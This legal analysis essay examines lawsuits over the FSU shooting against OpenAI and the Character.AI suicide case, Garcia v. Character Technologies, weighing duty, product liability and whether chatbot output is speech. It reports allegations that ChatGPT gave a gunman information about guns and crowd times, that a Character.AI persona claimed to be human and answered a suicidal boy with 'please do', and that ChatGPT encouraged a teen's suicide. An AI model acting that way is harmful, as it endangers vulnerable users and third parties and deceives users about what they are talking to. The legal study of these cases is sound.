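On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded six others. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026). In May 2026 Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in the federal court for the Northern District of Florida. She claims negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

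The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown summarised the allegations in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). Joshi alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner about certain guns, when the student union was crowded and what kinds of shootings attract attention. By her own account, it also helped him with homework and exercise, talked with him about loneliness and politics, advised him to see a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide hotline. She alleges that it "either defectively failed to connect the dots or else was never properly designed" to recognise a threat. She argues that it should have stopped taking part in the conversations and alerted a person who could decide whether the police needed to investigate.

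OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity.

Others have sued over the same shooting. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Mall, 2026), filed in July by a woman injured in the attack, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting and has separately sued the company over its safeguards (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). In September a federal judge sent the state's suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends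 Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

In the same month, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the widow's suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi responded in October that the First Amendment did not shield the company's conduct, Law360 also reported. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

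### How far *James* would help OpenAI

OpenAI's two arguments resemble Boggs's reasons for dismissing the claims against the game-makers. But *James* does not bind a court in Florida, where the test for a duty is easier to meet than Kentucky's. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises when a defendant's conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk". Whether the particular injury was foreseeable is a question of causation, usually for the jury. A judge following *McCain* could not simply repeat Boggs's finding that the killer's reaction was too unusual to foresee. But Florida, like Kentucky, does not ordinarily hold one person liable for another's crime, so the suit may still depend on an exception to that rule.

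The facts are also more directly connected to the crime than those in *James*. Joshi blames specific answers ChatGPT gave to Ikner's questions, whereas the Paducah parents blamed years of exposure to violent entertainment. Ikner exchanged about 13,000 messages with ChatGPT between March 2024 and the last minutes before the shooting, according to a Florida Phoenix review carried by News From The States. Mall alleges that on the day of the shooting, Ikner asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at his university, and then what would happen to the shooter.

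Still, Mall's detailed timeline includes no message announcing a plan. She relies on the cumulative effect of his questions. Brown objects that each had innocent explanations, since someone afraid of school shootings, for example, might ask what would follow one. Brown adds that the questions may have been scattered across many sessions, and that ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier ones when it answered the later ones. Mall answers that OpenAI introduced a memory feature, on by default, in or around 2024. The parties will need the account's records to settle this. On a motion to dismiss, the judge must accept the alleged messages as real, but she need not accept Mall's conclusion that they were "unmistakable red flags". Boggs also warned against judging foreseeability with hindsight.

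Even if the danger was foreseeable, OpenAI had no special relationship with the people in the student union. Its relationship was with Ikner, which makes *Tarasoff* the closer analogy. But in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* and held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn a man whom his patient later killed. The court reasoned that psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence and that a duty to warn would damage patients' trust. A court that would not impose this duty on a doctor who had met the patient would probably need a good reason to impose it on a software company.

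Joshi has a better argument under the cases on supplying the means for a crime. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to a visibly drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. As in the cases Boggs collected, the seller knew something alarming about the particular buyer. But an answer about a crowded building is information rather than a weapon, and *James* is strongest on this point, since Boggs could find no court that had treated information as the instrument of a crime. *Rice*, the *Hit Man* case, came close five years before *James*, but the publisher there had conceded that it meant to help murderers.

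If a court finds a duty, a superseding-cause defense will probably fail at this stage, because a judge who thinks OpenAI should have foreseen an attack can hardly call the attack an unforeseeable break in the chain of causation. OpenAI would do better to argue that its answers made no difference because the gunman could have found the same facts elsewhere. Mall alleges that the gunman "would have been unable" to carry out the attack without ChatGPT, which is hard to believe if the information was as easy to find as OpenAI maintains.

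### Design claims

Boggs noted that the Paducah parents did not complain about a video game's non-expressive features, such as its controls. The Florida plaintiffs have taken care to complain about such features in ChatGPT. Mall describes its memory, its tendency to flatter and its system for passing dangerous conversations to human reviewers as design features that OpenAI's engineers can adjust. In the Character.AI suit, the judge let some claims about the app's design proceed because the app may be a product, which George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists among the lessons of the case.

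Some of these features are closer to speech than others. Flattery consists of words, so a claim about it looks much like the claim in *James*. Failing to pass a conversation to a reviewer is further from speech, because one can describe the fault without objecting to anything ChatGPT wrote. But a reviewer could only have helped in this case by stopping the gunman, so calling the failure a design defect does little to avoid the question of whether OpenAI had to protect strangers from him.

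Mall's complaint also illustrates Boggs's worry about juries. It lists sixteen safeguards OpenAI could have used, from refusing questions about weapons to delaying the release of a model. If a jury found for her without explanation, nobody could tell which of the sixteen the law now required. A judge could reduce this problem by making the jurors state which omission they relied on, an option Boggs did not consider.

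### What the company knew, and the objection about monitoring

The largest factual difference between the cases is that OpenAI stored Ikner's messages and its software processed each one to reply, while the makers of *Doom* did not know Carneal existed. The simplest reason for the result in *James* therefore does not apply to OpenAI.

But OpenAI can store a conversation without knowing what is in it. Mall faults ChatGPT for never passing the messages to a human reviewer, so by her own account no human reviewed them. K-Mart's clerk could see that the customer was drunk, and the law treats what an employee learns at work as known to the employer, but it has no settled rule for information that only the employer's software has processed. OpenAI probably wins if a judge requires the actual awareness that Boggs found in the earlier cases. If it is enough that the company *should* have known, its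 own detection system becomes important evidence.

Mall quotes OpenAI's public description of that system. The company says it sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which may refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI published this description in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so it does not prove what the company was doing in April. But it weakens the claim that a duty to act would force companies to start monitoring private conversations, since OpenAI already scans them. A duty would let juries decide how readily the company must act on what it finds.

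Brown fears that companies facing liability for murder would report anyone who asks about guns, mental health or historical violence, which would swamp the police, bring innocent people into dangerous encounters with them, and drive users to foreign chatbots that ignore American law enforcement. The fear is reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million users ask about such subjects and ten are planning an attack. A detector that catches nine attackers and wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 for every attacker it caught. Human reviewers could clear most of them, but only by reading their conversations. A company would also have reason to err towards reporting, because a missed attacker can lead to a ruinous verdict, while a needless report rarely harms the company.

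This objection applies to Joshi's demand that ChatGPT alert a human. It is much weaker against her other demand, that ChatGPT stop answering, because software can end a conversation without any employee reading it. Brown replies that refusals make the product less useful to people with harmless purposes and do not stop a determined criminal. The same problem defeated the family in *Eimann*. It is less serious if the company must refuse only when the conversation itself shows the danger, as under *Braun*'s standard for advertisements.

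A court or legislature could limit a duty to report in a similar way. Since *Boynton*, Florida's legislature has required psychiatrists to tell the police when a patient makes a specific threat against an identified or readily available person and appears able and ready to carry it out. A similar rule for chatbot companies would prevent reports on most of the innocent users in the example, but it would probably not cover the messages in Mall's timeline, because they contain no such threat.

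## Whether chatbot output is speech: the Character.AI suit

The First Amendment defence works only if a suit targets speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first American judge to consider whether a language model's output is speech declined to decide, and the parties settled before she had to. Lawyers on both sides now cite her May 2025 order, which rests largely on the company's failure to explain why the output is speech.

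### The complaint

The Character.AI app lets users chat with "Characters" that play celebrities, fictional people or figures such as a therapist. Sewell Setzer III, who was fourteen, began using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to Characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to the app and did not understand that the Character called Daenerys was not real. On 28 February 2024 he promised the Character that he would come home to it, then asked what it would say if he could come home right now. It replied "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

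Garcia sued in October 2024. The main defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the two men had developed an earlier chatbot. She alleged that they had released a defective product to children while knowing its dangers. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, had to treat Garcia's factual allegations as true when she ruled on the motions to dismiss. Conway's order is one of the exhibits to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), a statement to a U.S. Senate subcommittee.

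### The company's defence

Character Technologies moved to dismiss in January 2025. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes its argument that chatbots are "novel technology, but the principles requiring dismissal are long settled". For support, the company pointed to earlier suits over suicides, including two described in Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025).

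In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company, partly over the song "Suicide Solution", after their nineteen-year-old son listened to Osbourne's records and killed himself. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the suit because the lyrics were neither directed toward causing imminent suicide nor likely to cause it. It added that the death was not foreseeable enough to create a duty of care.

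In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), the Dungeons & Dragons case that Judge Boggs later relied on in *James*, a mother claimed that her son became so absorbed in the game that he lost touch with reality. Garcia alleged something similar. The trial judge held that the First Amendment protected the game, but the Sixth Circuit affirmed under Kentucky law and did not reach the constitutional question. *Watters* therefore helps a chatbot company more on duty and product liability than on free speech.

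The company argued that its users have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source", not that a chatbot has rights. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) quotes that phrase from the company's reply brief. Garcia wanted a court order changing how the Characters interact with people, so a victory would have affected what other users could read. The law professor Clay Calvert pointed out for AEI that the company's argument spares a court from deciding who is speaking when a chatbot replies.

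Supreme Court precedent gives the argument some support. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the justices struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. They relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail and did not ask whether the foreign senders had any.

Garcia replied that words are not speech unless someone means something by them, and that a language model has no intentions. She also cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which the Eleventh Circuit refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person. The company answered that the *Miles* passage, three sentences in a humorous footnote, had nothing to do with the rights of listeners.

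### Judge Conway's rulings

Conway first let the company assert its users' rights. A litigant usually cannot rely on someone else's rights, but the Supreme Court has often let sellers do so for their customers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, a beer vendor could challenge a law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women.

The company still had to show that its users were receiving speech. It compared the Characters to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and to people talking on social media. Conway objected that the company had not explained how these things were alike. In *Brown*, by contrast, the justices had explained that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world.

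Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular viewpoint carries out a choice that people have made. She wondered whether the same is true if a company merely tells a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the model to decide what counts. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation "at this stage of the litigation", and so was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

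Conway's order postponed the question, though Garcia's lawyer told Courthouse News that a court had ruled for the first time that "AI chat is not speech". A company spokesperson said the judge was not ready to rule on all of its arguments, which is closer to what Conway wrote. Because the company could not yet rely on the First Amendment, she did not have to consider whether the Characters' words were incitement. Her order cites *James* and *Watters* but neither *Herceg* nor *McCollum*.

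On product liability, Conway accepted the rule in *James* that ideas and words are not products. But she found decisions that treated software as a product when the complaint was about how it worked. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial judge had held that the Lyft app was a product in a suit alleging that the app distracted a driver, who then hit someone. Conway concluded that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it.

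Conway's ruling on duty was more favorable to Garcia. In Florida a defendant generally has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, and Conway found no authority for Garcia's argument that control over the app was enough. Conway still found a duty under *McCain*, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She relied on allegations that the defendants knew the risks, some of which Google's own researchers had described. She did not explain how this general duty fits with the special rule on suicide, and an appeals court would probably have wanted an explanation.

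| Claim | Result | Conway's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Survived | The app is a product so far as the claim concerns its design |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia says she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers |
| Negligence | Survived | The company created a foreseeable risk and could control it |
| Negligence for breaking a statute on sexual displays to children online | Survived | Neither side properly argued whether the chats simulated sexual activity |
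| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Characters insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | The company received subscription fees and the boy's data, perhaps without giving enough in return |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not outrageous enough, and Garcia was neither its target nor present |

The wrongful death claim and the other remaining claims also went forward. Conway kept Google in the suit because Garcia had alleged that it supplied part of the technology and knowingly gave substantial help. Garcia herself dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet. Conway dismissed only one claim outright, and did so under Florida law rather than the First Amendment.

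### Design and content

Garcia's complaint that the app did not confirm users' ages is an easy case, because the company could fix that without changing what any Character writes, and a jury could judge the omission without reading the chats. Even if the output is speech, a court might apply a less demanding test to such a claim. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes that age-verification rules that do not depend on content are more likely to face intermediate scrutiny. A rule can survive that test if it serves a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

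The age-check claim is stronger against a First Amendment defense than it is on causation. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages twelve and over, and Sewell was fourteen, so an accurate age check would have let him in. Garcia would also have had to prove that the company should have excluded fourteen-year-olds or given them a more restricted version.

The Characters' human mannerisms are harder to classify. According to the complaint, the company programmed Characters to stutter and to write "Uhm" and "Heh", and many insisted that they were real people. Conway listed the mannerisms among the design choices. But the company could not remove them without changing what the Characters write. A novelist who gives a nervous character a stammer makes much the same choice. In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a suit over video games, a federal judge in Illinois rejected a similar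 attempt to separate features from content. He compared it to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers.

The claim that Characters pretended to be human may be stronger as a deception claim, because a false statement about what a customer is using is more like false advertising than fiction. But a Character that says it is real may only be playing its part, and a court would have to ask whether a fourteen-year-old could tell that it was.

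Conway's explanation makes the distinction harder to maintain. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". One could say the same of almost any harmful content. For example, a violent film reaches a child only because nobody stopped him from watching it. If that were enough, plaintiffs could rewrite most of the claims that failed in *James* as design claims. The distinction is more useful if a plaintiff has to prove that some change other than censoring the conversation would have prevented the harm.

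In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government. Such a statute could make chatbots products, but it could not remove any First Amendment protection their output has.

### The dispute over the order

In June 2025 the company asked Conway to let it appeal immediately, and FIRE (2025) filed a brief in support. FIRE argued that a language model's output reflects the choices of its developers, who select the training material and adjust the model until it produces what they want, and of its users, who steer it with their messages. It compared talking to the Daenerys Character to talking to an actor dressed as her, which is plainly expressive.

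FIRE also pointed to defamation suits against AI companies over false statements by chatbots. Defamation requires a statement, so those suits make no sense if the output is not speech. This is a good point, but a company gains little by winning the argument, since courts regularly award damages for defamatory speech.

Calvert, in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), found a mismatch in Conway's reasoning. Conway had accepted that the relevant rights belonged to users, who want to receive the words, but Barrett's question of whether the people running a platform had made an expressive choice concerns the company's rights. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, identifies the same tension: the company could assert users' right to receive speech, but the court would not yet call the chatbot's output speech.

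In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer disputed the idea that output is less expressive when a system gives people what they want. A superhero film that Disney makes purely to please paying audiences is still speech. She found it hard to imagine anything more expressive than words written to answer a person's own questions. But she thought Conway's product ruling "seems correct" because it let the case proceed on age checks and content controls without punishing the conversations themselves.

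TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief for Garcia before the ruling. It argued that a language model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It added that copyright law already denies protection to works no human created, and that a court needs evidence about how the technology works before it can decide.

The copyright comparison is weak because copyright decides who owns a work, and plenty of speech that nobody can own, such as a plain statement of fact, has full constitutional protection. The argument about intent is better. Conway agreed with the company that courts normally look for an intended message when someone *acts*, for example by burning a flag, and not when someone uses words. But courts developed that rule when all words came from people. Even the propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors. The precedents therefore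 establish that a listener's right does not depend on the speaker's legal status, but they do not establish that the right applies when there may be no speaker.

The critics still have the better argument overall. If the output were not speech, a state could apparently forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. Bambauer uses this example, and it is hard to answer under Garcia's theory. The need for evidence does not fully justify the delay either. Facts about training could show whether the *company* was expressing itself, but they matter much less to whether a *user* was reading something that conveyed ideas.

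Each side's position also weakens another part of its case. The more a company insists that its staff shaped the replies, the easier it is to hold the company responsible for them, and perhaps to argue that it intended them. Garcia's complaint, as FIRE noted, blamed the defendants' "words, what they said to Sewell" through the app, but her lawyers denied that those words were speech.

### Private replies to one user

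If a court does treat chatbot output as speech, the company would rely on *Herceg* and similar cases, but much of their reasoning assumes a publication that everyone receives in the same form. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal judge in Florida rejected a claim that violent television had led a boy to kill, reasoning in part that unusually sensitive viewers should not determine what everyone else may watch. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), a Texas case about a Tupac Shakur album, the judge feared that a duty to police recordings would leave only "the most bland, least controversial music". FIRE cited both decisions and predicted the same effect on AI.

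That prediction is less convincing for a chatbot. A record company cannot make a gentler version of an album for one depressed listener, but a chatbot company can end a role-play with one suicidal user without changing anyone else's conversations. Some blandness would remain, because software will sometimes wrongly flag users who are writing fiction or joking. An unnecessary message about a crisis line is annoying, but it harms the user far less than the mistaken reports to police that worry critics of the shooting suits.

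Plaintiffs can use the court's reasoning in *McCollum* to distinguish the case, because a chatbot interacts with a particular user. The parents had relied on *Weirum*, the California case about the radio contest. The court rejected the comparison because Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and had not been urging particular listeners to act or interacting with them as they listened.

Courts have also allowed punishment for private words to a suicidal person. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court of Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend by text and telephone to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence. But some private speech of this kind is still protected. *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) involved a man who sought out suicidal people online. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban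 on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it.

Judge Rubin's reasoning in *Herceg* about imminence and the danger to other publications applies less strongly to replies tailored to one user. But he also required that the words advocate the act, and Garcia might have struggled to show that. The Character's last message, "Please do", answered Sewell's question about coming home and did not explicitly mention death. Garcia would have needed the rest of the conversation to show that the message encouraged suicide, and that evidence was mixed. In an earlier exchange, Sewell told the Character that he would "keep living", apparently because it had asked him not to hurt himself. Negligence suited her case better than incitement because she could argue that the company should have recognised the danger and interrupted the role-play, whatever the last message meant.

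### The settlement and the later suits

No appeals court reviewed the order. By March 2026 the case had settled "without a definitive answer", Lyons (2026) wrote in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*. The court dismissed the settled Character.AI cases in October 2026, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026). Character.AI declared bankruptcy the same month, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

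A federal trial judge's order binds no other court, and even Conway's colleagues in the Middle District may disagree with it. It remains influential mainly because there is so little other authority. Moen surveyed federal dockets and the websites of attorneys general up to 25 October 2026, counted one substantive ruling, and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

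Other families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI. In the best-known suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. The older media cases matter more in that case than they did in Florida, because *Weirum* and *McCollum* are both California decisions. A judge who follows both would have to decide whether ChatGPT's replies were more like Osbourne's recordings or the disc jockey's live appeals.
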